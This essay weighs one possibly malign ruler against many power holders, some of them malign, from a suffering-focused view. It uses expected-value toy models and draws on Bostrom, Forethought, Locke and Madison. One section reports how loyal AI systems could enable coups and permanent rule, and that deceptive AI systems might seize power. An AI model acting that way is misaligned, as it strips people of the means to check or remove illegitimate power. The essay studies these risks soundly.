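# One ruler who may be malign, or many power holders of whom some will be: which is worse for a future with less suffering

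## The choice between one ruler who may be malign and many holders of whom some will be

People who care above all about preventing suffering have to ask whether it would be worse for one ruler or many power holders to control the long-term future. A single ruler of everything, whether a person, a group or an artificial intelligence (AI), would probably not be a sadist, but a sadist in that position would leave no refuge. If power stays divided among thousands or millions of holders, a sadist is unlikely to capture the whole, but some of the holders will almost certainly be sadists, and each of them will have a part of the world to be cruel in.

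Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a hundred would use great power to torment others, and that power is assigned by lottery. With one winner, the chance of a tormentor is 1 per cent. With a hundred winners, the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent, and with a thousand it is above 99.99 per cent, though the tormentors would then hold only about a hundredth of the power. Real power is not assigned by lottery, and the people who win it by competing may differ considerably from the average.

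### Sole control and divided control

A world under one authority is usually called a *singleton*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) he applies it to any world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can block every threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that stays in the background and does little more than guarantee security. Even a moral code could qualify, if everyone followed it and enforced it on one another. A singleton may contain many different kinds of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

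Unless stated otherwise, "singleton" below means sole control by one person, small group or AI. A democratic world government divides power among its voters, so it raises different worries from a dictator. Bostrom's wider definition still matters in one case, because many power holders who all live under a single unbreakable rule would also form a singleton by that definition, and some people want that arrangement.

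Bostrom warned that with a singleton, "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many turns bad, outside forces limit the damage. Rivals overtake or invade it, some of its people emigrate, technology arrives from abroad, and happier societies nearby give reformers a model. A bad singleton faces none of these checks because no other society exists outside its control. But Bostrom also argued that only a singleton may be able to solve some problems, including arms races and a scramble to burn up the resources of space, and he judged it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

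A *pluralistic future* is one in which many independent power holders each control a lasting share of power and resources. The holders could be states, companies, individuals or AIs. A thousand governors who all answer to one dictator do not meet this definition because they are not independent. Warlords whose truce ends with one victor do not meet it either, because their shares of power do not last and the result is a singleton.

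### Suffering risks and the people who put them first

A *suffering risk*, or *s-risk*, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, though definitions of that scale differ slightly. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, require severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, measures significance relative to expected future suffering. Gloor also counts as an s-risk a future in which 99 per cent of an astronomically large population live very well and 1 per cent suffer greatly. A future with many power holders, a few of them sadists, therefore belongs in the same category as a world empire ruled by a sadist.

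A single malign ruler could cause a worse kind of outcome than some malign holders among many. Sotala and Gloor use "astronomical suffering outcome" for a case in which a fraction of the population suffers hellishly, and the suffering of that fraction alone outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", lives full of suffering outnumber lives full of happiness at some point in time, and in a "pan-generational" one, they do so across all the lives that will ever exist. Malign holders of a small share of power would normally bring about an astronomical suffering outcome and nothing worse, whereas a sadist who ruled everything permanently could bring about a pan-generational one.

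How much that difference matters depends on one's moral outlook. A *downside-focused view* in practice gives priority to making bad outcomes less likely over making very good ones more likely. Some people hold such a view on principle. They may think that adding happy people to the world has little value in itself, or that the worst off have the first claim on everyone's help. Others weigh happiness and suffering more or less equally but think that terrible futures are likely, or easier to prevent than wonderful ones are to bring about, which is why Gloor defines the term by what a view recommends in practice. Upside-focused people care most about the chance of a vast and flourishing civilisation. They may still consider a future with 1 per cent of its people in torment a triumph, while a strongly downside-focused person may judge that future almost entirely by the 1 per cent.

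### Four kinds of bad controller

Rulers can cause mass suffering because they enjoy it, because they want revenge, because their beliefs demand it, or because they do not care.

Sadists enjoy the pain of others. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) gives the example of Mao Zedong, who enjoyed watching torture and imitating what the victims went through.

Vengeful rulers want particular people to suffer for what they did, far more than deterrence requires. On Hitler's instructions, executioners hanged the men behind the 1944 assassination attempt with piano wire and filmed their deaths. According to the armaments minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film and had his staff show it repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann treat the episode as sadism, but it was also revenge, and the two motives will often be hard to tell apart. Revenge is the more common motive,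 though. DiGiovanni observes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that few people want suffering for its own sake, but many feel that those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer.

A fanatic who believes that a whole class of people is evil, or that a sacred cause requires their torment, can torment them out of duty, without pleasure or a personal grievance. Gloor lists hatred of outgroups among the historical causes of mass suffering, with the Holocaust as the example.

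An indifferent ruler doesn't want to hurt anyone but doesn't consider the victims. Factory farming is the standard example of such indifference, since nobody keeps a pig in a crate in order to distress it. DiGiovanni puts the number of land animals killed for meat at 10 billion or more each year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020.

A *malign actor* here means someone who would use power to cause severe suffering, whether from sadism, vengefulness or fanatical belief. The definition excludes indifference for two reasons. First, suffering that arises as a by-product tends to shrink when a painless method becomes cheap, as may happen if cultivated meat replaces slaughter, whereas a malign actor wants the suffering and will use better technology to produce more of it. Second, the contrast between a small chance of total harm under one ruler and the certainty of a small harm under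 many holders arises only for a trait that few people have. Indifference to animals, for example, is very common, so neither sole nor divided control offers an obvious escape from it.

Indifference could still well account for more of the suffering to expect from the future than malice does, since deliberate cruelty is, as DiGiovanni grants, an unlikely goal for any given agent. DiGiovanni describes rulers who force astronomical numbers of digital beings to do the computing work of an interstellar civilisation, or who run simulations of evolution so detailed that the creatures inside them can feel. Others might seed barren planets with wildlife and leave it to hunger and disease. The s-risk from digital workers is unlikely by default if engineers can easily build ones that do not suffer, but if this is hard, an indifferent ruler may not bother. A comparison of sole and divided control that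 looks only at malign actors would therefore go wrong if one arrangement also made rulers more callous.

"Malign" here also differs from "malevolent" in the psychological literature. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" for people with strongly elevated Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or sadism. Their definition includes a cold schemer who wants only power and admiration, though such a person need not be malign in the sense used here. It can also miss someone who is malign, such as a sincere fanatic with an unremarkable personality. A malign actor need not be human either. DiGiovanni suggests that training could favour spiteful or vengeful tendencies in an AI, and that a small error could make an AI meant to reduce suffering increase it instead. A low-stakes reversal of this kind happened at OpenAI, when a bug caused a language model to maximise the outputs that people rated poorly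 instead of minimising them.

### Why the choice could be permanent

Tyrants have always been limited by their need for other people and by their own mortality. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall, and workers can strike. Stalin's successors began to empty the labour camps within weeks of his death.

Advanced AI could free a ruler from depending on other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen. Leaders replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person or a small group. Strikes and civil disobedience then lose their force, because machines do the work and the fighting. Eventually the new ruler can replace even the allies who helped seize power, and no longer has to keep anyone content. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level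 system, if such systems use computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

Death may not limit a ruler either. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AI of general human ability and with mind uploading, a hypothetical technology that would copy a person's mind into a computer and so let a dictator live on indefinitely. Nobody would remain to hold the dictator's cruelty in check. A mortal ruler could get much the same result through an institution, using a method described in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. The institution's founders write a constitution, train an AI to understand it and to aim to enforce it, and give that AI the power to do so. They store copies of the AI in several places, so that losing one does no harm. They also arrange for the original version to return and check whether later versions have kept to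 its goals. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets the founders in its own way, but in this one a copy of the original AI would always be available to correct later interpretations.

The same method would work for a malign actor who held one part of a pluralistic future. That actor would only have to keep the neighbours out, not conquer them. Permanence therefore makes both prospects worse, because the single tyrant's empire would not fall and the smaller malign territory might not either.

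All of this is a forecast, and its weak point is that a ruler who hands everything to machines depends on their loyalty. Forethought acknowledges that a coup leader might unwittingly rely on deceptive AI systems that later take power for themselves. It also holds that early countermeasures could bring the risk of AI-enabled coups down to very low levels. But even a modest chance of permanent rule deserves substantial weight, because a rule that lasted for millions of years would do far more harm than one that lasted for decades.

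Computers could also fit far more victims into a given territory, because digital minds would need hardware and energy but no food or farmland. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, about a hundred trillion times the roughly 10^11 humans who have ever lived. A power holder with a billionth of the stars in the Milky Way would own at least a hundred of them. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer, as DiGiovanni notes. If they could not, there would be far fewer possible victims under either arrangement. If they could, a sadist with a tiny share of the stars could still cause a great deal of suffering.

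### Three positions

Some people would spread power as widely as they can, so that no malign actor ever holds all of it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* makes a version of this case and tentatively puts the best number of power holders between ten thousand and a million. That estimate is for reaching a near-best future, not for minimizing suffering, and Forethought concedes that more holders make it more likely that at least one will be a "destroyer" who sets out to ruin what the others value. Others would concentrate power, because they see every additional holder as another opening for a malign actor. A third camp would share power but bind every holder to a ban on extreme cruelty. The three camps disagree about how likely a sole ruler is to be malign, how much harm a malign minority could do with its share of power, how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of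 suffering, and whether a small harm that is certain is better or worse than a small chance of a total one.

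## When the two options carry the same expected harm

A sole ruler with a 1 per cent chance of being malign can carry the same expected harm as a divided world in which malign actors hold 1 per cent of the resources. Whether the two are equal depends on a few assumptions, which a toy model makes easier to see. The model does not come from published work, and its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not to estimate how many people are malign.

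### The baseline

All the resources of the future count here as one unit. Holders who are not malign turn each unit of resources into g units of happiness, and malign holders turn each unit into b units of suffering. The exchange rate, k, is the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. Someone with a k of 10 would accept one unit of suffering only in return for at least ten units of happiness. A unit of resources in malign hands is therefore worth −kb, which is −10b for that person.

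Let q be the probability that a sole ruler is malign. With probability 1 − q the ruler devotes everything to happiness, which is worth g, and with probability q the ruler devotes everything to suffering, which is worth −kb. The expected value of the singleton is therefore:

(1 − q)g − kqb

In the pluralistic future, let m be the share of resources that malign actors hold. The letter m stands for a share of resources and not of heads, so if one holder in a hundred is malign but owns 30 per cent of everything, m is 30 per cent. If nobody knows in advance how large the malign share will be, m is its average over the possibilities. The other holders produce happiness with the remaining 1 − m, and the expected value of the pluralistic future is:

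(1 − m)g − kmb

Subtracting the singleton's value from this leaves:

(q − m)(g + kb)

The second bracket is the difference between a unit of resources in ordinary hands and the same unit in malign hands. It is always positive, so the ranking depends only on the first bracket. Divided power is better if q is larger than m, sole rule is better if q is smaller, and the two tie if q equals m.

The exchange rate has no effect on the ranking. Suppose that q is 2 per cent, m is 1 per cent, and g and b are both 1:

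| Exchange rate (k) | Value of singleton | Value of pluralistic future | Advantage of dividing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 100 | −1.02 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | −19.02 | −9.01 | 10.01 |

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally and someone with a k of 1,000 both prefer to divide power here, though the choice matters about 500 times as much to the second person. If q and m swapped values, both would prefer a sole ruler. In this simple case, caring more about suffering is no reason to favour either arrangement.

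The two people do disagree about whether these futures are worth having. The pluralistic future in the table contains 99 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, so a person with a k of 100 would narrowly prefer that it never came about. Althaus uses 100 to 1 as an example of a high exchange rate in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. He argues that people should lean towards preventing s-risks over preventing extinction if their exchange rate exceeds the ratio of good to bad they expect.

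Althaus also doubts that happiness and suffering have objective units, so a figure such as 100 to 1 is imprecise unless one specifies which happiness and which suffering it compares. The same person might demand many years of flourishing in return for a minute of torture but only an hour of it for a week of depression. This makes it hard to state one's own k, but it does not change the ranking, because if we count suffering in units twice as large, b halves and k doubles, and kb stays the same.

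The ranking also stays the same if cruelty takes few resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) raises the possibility that some bad things take far fewer resources to create than the good things that would compensate for them. In the model, b would then be much larger than g, which would raise the stakes in the same way as a higher k.

### Drawing the holders by lot

The simplest case in which q equals m is the lottery from the opening example, where one person in a hundred is malign and N winners share all power equally. With two winners from a large population, there is a 98.01 per cent chance that neither is malign, a 1.98 per cent chance that exactly one is, and a 0.01 per cent chance that both are. The expected malign share of power is therefore 0.99 per cent (half of 1.98) plus 0.01 per cent, which is 1 per cent, the same as with a single winner.

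The same holds for any number of winners, because each share has a 1 per cent chance of going to a malign person however many shares there are. What changes is how the harm is distributed over the possible outcomes:

| Number of holders (N) | Chance of at least one malign holder | Average malign share when there is one | Expected malign share | Standard deviation of malign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
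| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1% | 10 points |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5% | 1% | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 63% | 1.6% | 1% | 1 point |
| 10,000 | virtually 100% | 1% | 1% | 0.1 points |

Multiplying the second column by the third gives 1 per cent in every row, because the more likely it is that some holders are malign, the smaller the share they hold when there are any. The standard deviation, in percentage points, measures how far the malign share typically strays from its average, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of holders. With a single holder the malign share is either 0 or 100 per cent, while with 10,000 it would almost always lie between 0.7 and 1.3 per cent.

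Voting theorists know this equivalence well. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation*, Aziz (2020) considers two people who want opposite things. They can toss a coin, or each can have their way half of the time. The two solutions are mathematically equivalent because the probability and the time share are both one half. In the same way, a 1 per cent chance of ruling everything is mathematically equivalent to a guaranteed 1 per cent of everything. Aziz adds that many people dislike leaving important decisions to a coin toss, and suggests that the mathematics may be especially useful for dividing time and budgets.

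The table is based on independent draws, and real holders might not be independent. Forethought points out that a small number of people who seize power together would probably be a close-knit group with similar backgrounds, such as employees of one AI laboratory. Such similarity leaves the expected malign share at 1 per cent but keeps the spread wide. If the correlation in malignity between any two holders were only 0.1, the malign share among 10,000 holders would have about the same standard deviation as among ten independent ones. If the correlation were perfect, all or none of them would be malign, just as with a single ruler. Counting holders can therefore greatly exaggerate how well a divided world is protected from total capture.

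### What the tie depends on

The two options carry the same expected harm only if five assumptions hold: that the power holders are chosen at random, that harm is proportional to resources, that power holders do not affect one another, that resources are equally productive under both orders, and that only the average outcome matters. None of these is likely to be exactly true.

Power seldom goes to people at random. Althaus and Baumann suggest that malevolent people may be over-represented among business, military and political leaders, partly because they are often obsessed with power and partly because their traits may help them win it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* applies this point to centralised control of AI, arguing that when one organisation holds ultimate power, the fight to control it favours ruthless people. This selection does not break the tie if it raises q and m equally. If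 it is stronger for one supreme post than for many smaller ones, q exceeds m and divided power is better. But if people could vet one ruler more carefully than a million holders, q might fall below m, and sole rule would then be better.

Harm might also rise faster or slower than the resources behind it. Suppose it rises with the square root of resources, because the first few prisons or computers cause most of the damage. A malign holder of one hundredth of the world's resources could then do a tenth as much harm as a malign sole ruler, and dividing power among a hundred randomly drawn holders would multiply the expected harm by ten. If harm instead rose with the square of resources, because the worst cruelties required enormous scale, the same division would cut the expected harm to a hundredth.

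A similar issue came up in a discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025). A commenter, OscarD, observed that drawing fewer power holders at random "just increases the variance" in how much power good people have. The higher variance is bad on average only if good people's power has diminishing returns, so that 10 per cent of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as 1 per cent. MacAskill agreed that this was the intended argument. Moorhouse replied that someone with this view might also think there are particular ways to do a great deal of harm, in which case expected harm could grow with the number of actors much as the good does.

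The model also leaves out how holders would interact, when in reality they would bargain, make laws and fight. The Center for Reducing Suffering hopes that social pressure and legal protections might keep a sadistic minority in check, but grants that new technology could multiply the harm such a minority does. Forethought expects large gains from *moral trade*, in which people strike mutually agreeable deals for moral reasons. A minority that cared about digital minds could, for example, pay everyone else to treat them well. But holders can also make *threats*, which are commitments to make things worse by someone else's values unless that person gives something up. In Forethought's example, Alice, who does not care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them to extort resources from Bob, who does. Alice need not be malign to do this, although Althaus and Baumann think that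 malevolent people are probably less opposed to threats than the average person. Whether contact between holders favours divided power or sole rule therefore depends on whether trade and law prevent more suffering than threats and conflict cause.

Either arrangement could be more productive. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that coordination failures could start races to the bottom, in which places that protect digital workers lose out to places that exploit them. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that large central institutions tend to stagnate and stifle innovation. The comparison shifts toward sole rule if rivalry wastes more than central control or makes ordinary power holders more callous, and toward divided power if central control does more of either.

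The last assumption is risk neutrality, which means caring only about the average outcome. But Bostrom and colleagues think most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of none, even though the expected number of lives is one in both cases. When the expected harm is equal, an observer who especially dreads the worst outcome will prefer divided power, while one who thinks it worse to accept a certain atrocity than to gamble on avoiding it will prefer a sole ruler.

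### Letting the two orders differ

Most of these complications fit into the model if happiness and suffering per unit of resources can take different values under each order. Let g_S and b_S be the values for the singleton, and g_P and b_P the values for the pluralistic future. The expected values become:

Singleton: (1 − q)g_S − kq·b_S

Pluralistic future: (1 − m)g_P − km·b_P

Selection still affects the result through q and m. Waste lowers g_S or g_P, and restraints on malign holders lower b_S or b_P. If non-malign holders also cause suffering, through indifference or by carrying out a threat, we multiply that suffering by k and subtract it from g_S or g_P. Where harm is not proportional to resources, b_S and b_P are averages for holdings of the size in question. These formulas cannot represent risk aversion, because they are averages.

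The advantage of dividing power is now:

[(1 − m)g_P − (1 − q)g_S] + k[q·b_S − m·b_P]

When only malign holders cause suffering, the first bracket is the happiness dividing power adds and the second is the suffering it prevents. If both are positive, divided power is better at every exchange rate, and if both are negative, sole rule is. If they have opposite signs, which is better depends on k.

Suppose q and m are both 1 per cent, so the baseline would give a tie. Rivalry wastes a fifth of what ordinary holders could achieve, so g_S is 1 and g_P is 0.8. Neighbours partly restrain malign holders, so b_P is 1, while nothing restrains a malign sole ruler, so b_S is 2. For someone with a k of 10, the singleton is worth 0.79 and the pluralistic future about 0.69, so sole rule is better. For someone with a k of 100, the values are −1.01 and about −0.21, so divided power is better. If central control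 were more wasteful than rivalry and malign holders did more harm per unit of resources in a divided world, the preferences would reverse, and the person who cared more about suffering would want the single ruler.

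## The case for spreading power as insurance

The case for dividing power resembles the case for insuring a house. Householders accept a small, certain loss to avoid a ruinous one, and supporters of division accept the harm that a malign minority does so that no malign actor can ever rule everything. The comparison makes the policy look fairer than it is, because householders pay their own premiums, while here the malign minority's victims bear the loss for everyone else's safety.

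The argument has four premises:

1. Total control by a malign ruler is the worst thing that could happen.
2. People who win sole power are more likely to be malign than people in general.
3. Once a malign ruler has total control, nobody may be able to take it away.
4. In a divided world, the other holders can outbid, contain or outlast a malign minority.

The first premise alone does not favour division, because under the baseline assumptions the expected harm is the same either way. Someone who accepts only that premise would prefer division only if they were also averse to risk. The second premise favours division by raising q above m. The fourth does so by reducing the malign share or the harm that malign holders do with it.

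Rose Hadshar supports the third premise in *Extreme power concentration*, arguing that AI tools for surveillance, persuasion and control could let a small group entrench its rule. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single centre of power is a single point of failure, which attracts attackers and extortionists. Even a benevolent sole ruler is therefore a risk, because whoever captured that ruler's apparatus would control the whole world.

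The fourth premise is weakest where it relies on outlasting malign power holders, because AI systems that could preserve a world empire could also preserve a malign enclave. Outbidding or containing malign holders looks more promising, provided that their neighbours are stronger and care enough to act.

### Lions, foxes and factions

John Locke made this argument in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) against people who wanted an absolute monarch to keep the peace. They granted that subjects need laws and judges to protect them from one another, but held that the monarch should be above the law. Locke replied that this supposes people are so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes but "are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions."

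Locke thought that a throne does not improve people, but he did not assume that monarchs are worse than anyone else. Someone who would have been violent in the wilderness would probably be no better as a monarch, with a learned class to justify the violence and an army to silence critics. Locke judged it much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than at the mercy of 100,000 men acting separately, because the commander has 100,000 times the force and nobody can be sure that his will is better than other people's.

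Locke thought one person with 100,000 units of force was more dangerous than 100,000 people with one unit each, though the total force is the same. Free people can defend themselves against a single attacker on roughly equal terms, whereas the subjects of an absolute ruler have disarmed themselves and armed the ruler. Since single attackers often fail and the ruler always succeeds, harm rises faster than force, and dividing the force reduces the harm.

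This reasoning applies only to those who can defend themselves. Locke's 100,000 men can harm one another, but they can also resist. A digital mind that a malign holder creates and keeps on a private computer cannot resist, so its owner is already an absolute monarch over it, however many other power holders there are. Locke also noted that monarchs have a selfish reason to protect their subjects, just as owners do to protect working animals, but a ruler whose machines did all the work would lose that reason.

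Locke also thought a good ruler was not enough to keep people safe. Early peoples might trust one excellent person with power, but time "had brought in successors of another stamp", and people could feel safe only once a collective body made laws that bound its own members. Locke therefore recommended sharing power under law, not dividing it among 100,000 petty despots.

James Madison (1787), in *The Federalist 10*, added the argument that a large republic is better protected against factions than a small one. He was defending the proposed American Constitution against the fear that factions would tear a large republic apart. He defined a faction as a group whose shared passion or interest runs against the rights of others or the good of the whole. Madison thought the causes of faction could be removed only by abolishing liberty, which would be worse than faction itself, or by giving everyone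 the same opinions, which is impossible. He therefore looked for ways to control the effects. A majority can vote down a minority faction, but voting gives no protection when the faction is itself a majority. Madison thought that size would help there: "Extend the sphere, and you take in a greater variety of parties and interests". In a large republic a majority is less likely to share a bad motive, and those who do share one find it harder to discover their strength and act together. People with a dishonourable purpose also trust one another less the more accomplices they need.

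Madison also argued that a large republic is more likely to elect good representatives, because it has more suitable candidates for each seat and a dishonest candidate has to deceive more voters. But he conceded that people of "sinister designs" could still win votes by intrigue and then betray the voters.

Simple probability supports Madison when the fault is rare. If one person in a hundred is malign, a ruler drawn at random has a 1 per cent chance of being malign, but the chance that most of three independently drawn rulers are malign is only about 0.03 per cent. The effect reverses when the fault is common. If 60 per cent of people do not care about digital minds, one random ruler has a 60 per cent chance of not caring, while the chance that most of 101 random power holders do not care is about 98 per cent. Extending the sphere protects minorities who have a vote and allies, but it may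 do little for victims without them.

Madison's remedy also needs a common government in which the majority can act. If each power holder is sovereign at home, nobody can outvote a malign one there. Madison expected factious leaders to "kindle a flame" in their own states but fail to spread it to the others. That protects the Union, but a downside-focused reader also counts the people harmed in those leaders' states. The checks Madison had in mind may also not survive AI. In an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries at human speed will carry over, since a leader with a vast, fast AI workforce might bypass them.

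### Why a few rare people could matter so much

Locke and Madison wanted to limit the damage bad people do. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) argues that spreading power also gives some of it to the rare good people. Its central model, which it credits to William MacAskill, has three types of power holder. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who work for the liberation of all beings, hold the right values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing lives. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers" would be content with a pleasant human utopia in the Milky Way and care little about anything further away.

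Suppose that the holders auction off space after an explosion in AI capabilities. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, while distant galaxies stay cheap. Bodhisattvas and rivals buy those. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, with equal resources on average, the fraction of the possible value that the future achieves is:

B/(R + B)

Almost all of the universe is distant, so the easygoers hardly affect this fraction even if they are 99.9 per cent of the power holders, and one bodhisattva among a thousand of them could secure nearly everything.

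Let p be the probability that any given holder is a bodhisattva, and r the probability that the holder is a rival. If the holders are independent and there are N of them, the expected fraction is:

[p/(p + r)] × [1 − (1 − p − r)^N]

The first bracket is the average share of the distant galaxies that goes to bodhisattvas when at least one holder is a bodhisattva or a rival. The second bracket is the chance that there is at least one such holder. Otherwise, nobody does much with the galaxies, and their value in the model is roughly zero.

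Forethought's example sets p and r at 1 in 10,000 each. On average, a single ruler achieves 0.01 per cent of the possible value, 1,000 holders achieve about 9 per cent, 10,000 achieve about 43 per cent, and 100,000 achieve almost exactly 50 per cent. Adding more holders beyond that makes the result more predictable but doesn't raise the average, because the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals grow equally on average.

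How soon the curve levels off depends on how rare the two types are, and Forethought can only guess at that. It supposes that 0.1 to 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing the most good as they see it, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of those would start from the right intuitions. Multiplied together, these give a figure between one in a million and one in four. At one in four, a dozen holders are enough, while at one in a million, value keeps rising until there are about a million holders. Averaged over this range, each tenfold increase in the number of holders adds roughly the same amount of value, up to about 10^5 or 10^6 holders. If rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, the curve levels off sooner, at about 1/r holders. And if more than a tenth of holders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas get only a very small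 share of the total, which makes this reason for spreading power much weaker.

### Goods that everyone wants a little

Even if most holders want resources mainly for their own projects, they may share some weaker wishes. A *moral public good* is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, and that benefits everyone who wants it, whoever pays. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that they all want, perhaps civilisations of happy people. Acting alone, each owner spends everything on self-simulations. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much,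 and is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

In this simple case, where everyone always wants more of both goods, the deal benefits participants only if there are enough of them. People who value the shared good a thousandth as much as their private project need at least a thousand contributors, and people who value it a millionth as much need a million. *The value of moral diversity* treats ratios between one and a millionth as the most plausible. Over that range, each tenfold increase in the number of power holders again brings steady gains, up to about a million holders.

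A larger example shows how much depends on coordination. Either one dictator or ten billion people have $100 trillion to spend, and each person values self-simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good. The dictator spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on self-simulations. If the ten billion people act separately, they spend $4 trillion on basic needs, $96 trillion on self-simulations and nothing on the shared good. If they can bind one another to contribute, they spend $1 trillion on basic needs and $99 trillion on the shared good.

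But each owner would do even better by keeping their money while others paid. Forethought knows of no fully reliable voluntary solution to this free-riding. Social pressure probably works only in communities of hundreds or thousands, and people could escape contracts in new ways, such as by altering their own minds so that they no longer valued the good. Forethought favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for, and it warns against millions of independent territories with no way to compel contributions. This complicates the insurance argument, because independence protects power holders from a malign central ruler but also stops them from funding what they all want.

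Spreading power among more people can even reduce spending on shared goods. A dictator who wants only a fixed amount of private luxury spends the rest on shared goods. A million owners who each want that same amount would together spend a million times as much on luxury first. But people who always give a fixed fraction of their resources to good causes, as many seem to do now, would give the same total however society divided its resources.

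A dictator might not need partners on Earth either. Under *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, agents treat their own choices as evidence about the choices of similar, distant agents they can never contact. A dictator who reasoned this way and gave up self-simulations would have evidence that vast numbers of similar agents elsewhere were doing the same, and so would get much the same bargain as the million galaxy owners without sharing power. Whether real rulers would act on this depends on their theory of rational choice and on how similar they think those distant agents are.

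For someone worried about suffering, the content of the shared goal matters more than the number of contributors. Preventing torture is a plausible shared goal, and if many power holders cared about it even weakly, together they could fund a great deal of protection. But they could also pool resources for cruel goals. Forethought lists sadism among the bad goals that people might share, and excessive punishment of wrongdoers among the things they might coordinate to fund. A million people who cared a thousandth as much about punishing the wicked as about their private projects would, in the simple case, spend everything on punishment. Forethought does not expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. Still, the wish to see wrongdoers suffer is far more common than sadism, so a coalition could support cruelty without being made up of sadists. Forethought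 also warns that coordination could make groups easier to threaten, and that downside-focused agents would bear this risk with less gain to offset it.

### Reflection among equals

A sole ruler may never hear a serious objection. *The value of moral diversity* describes a dictator surrounded by people who depend on the ruler for everything and have no wish to argue. Other power holders are free to disagree, and their arguments might improve one another's values. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one holder to somewhere between ten and a hundred, or from one uniform group to several different ones. The benefit would disappear if the holders avoided one another and talked only to loyal friends and flattering AI systems.

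A larger group may also include advocates for rare values. A holder who cared about a neglected type of being could use AI labour to develop the best case for it and then persuade the others. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a draft paper in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen similarly argue that society gains when some people explore unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few may be real advances, as the first calls to abolish slavery were. Forethought thinks that this benefit stops growing at about 10,000 holders. By then the group would probably include somebody willing to have AI systems build the strongest case for every known moral view and invent millions of new ones, so individual advocates would no longer be needed.

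These benefits are greater with some kinds of bad power holder than with others. Argument could persuade someone indifferent to digital minds to take their suffering seriously, and might change the mind of a fanatic whose cruelty rests on a false belief. It seems unlikely to change a sadist, who already knows that the victims suffer and wants them to.

### One holder who can ruin everything

Having more holders brings all the benefits described so far, but it also brings one large risk. *The value of moral diversity* adds a fourth type to its model, the "destroyer", whose presence among the holders reduces the value of the future to zero. One example is a holder who triggers vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. Another is a "locust", who values expanding through space as fast as possible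 and so starts a race that wastes most of the resources there. A reckless holder might also threaten destruction to extort concessions.

As what it calls a wild guess, Forethought puts the rate of destroyers between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. With d as the rate of destroyers, the expected value becomes:

[p/(p + r)] × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − r)^N]

The second bracket is now the chance that there is no destroyer and at least one bodhisattva or rival. The table applies this formula to the earlier example, in which bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000:

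| Number of holders (N) | No destroyers | Destroyers 1 in a million | Destroyers 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 43.2% | 42.8% | 15.9% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 45.2% | 0.002% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0% | 18.4% | virtually 0% |

When few people hold power, there is probably no bodhisattva among them, so a destroyer would have little to destroy and adding holders is nearly all gain. Once a bodhisattva is likely, each new holder mainly adds risk. When Forethought averages over its guesses about all the rates, value rises with the number of holders up to about 10,000 and then falls. Without destroyers, value keeps rising until there are somewhere between 100,000 and a million holders.

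Forethought gives this objection less weight than the benefits because it doubts that one holder could destroy so much alone. It thinks the most plausible route is for a holder to settle far away and act in secret until it is too late for anyone to respond. The others would very likely foresee this and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment not to do it. They would have to set this requirement before the holders disperse, while they still control who can leave. Forethought's overall best guess is that the ideal number of holders is higher than its models suggest, partly because the models don't account for how the contest for concentrated power tends to select bad people.

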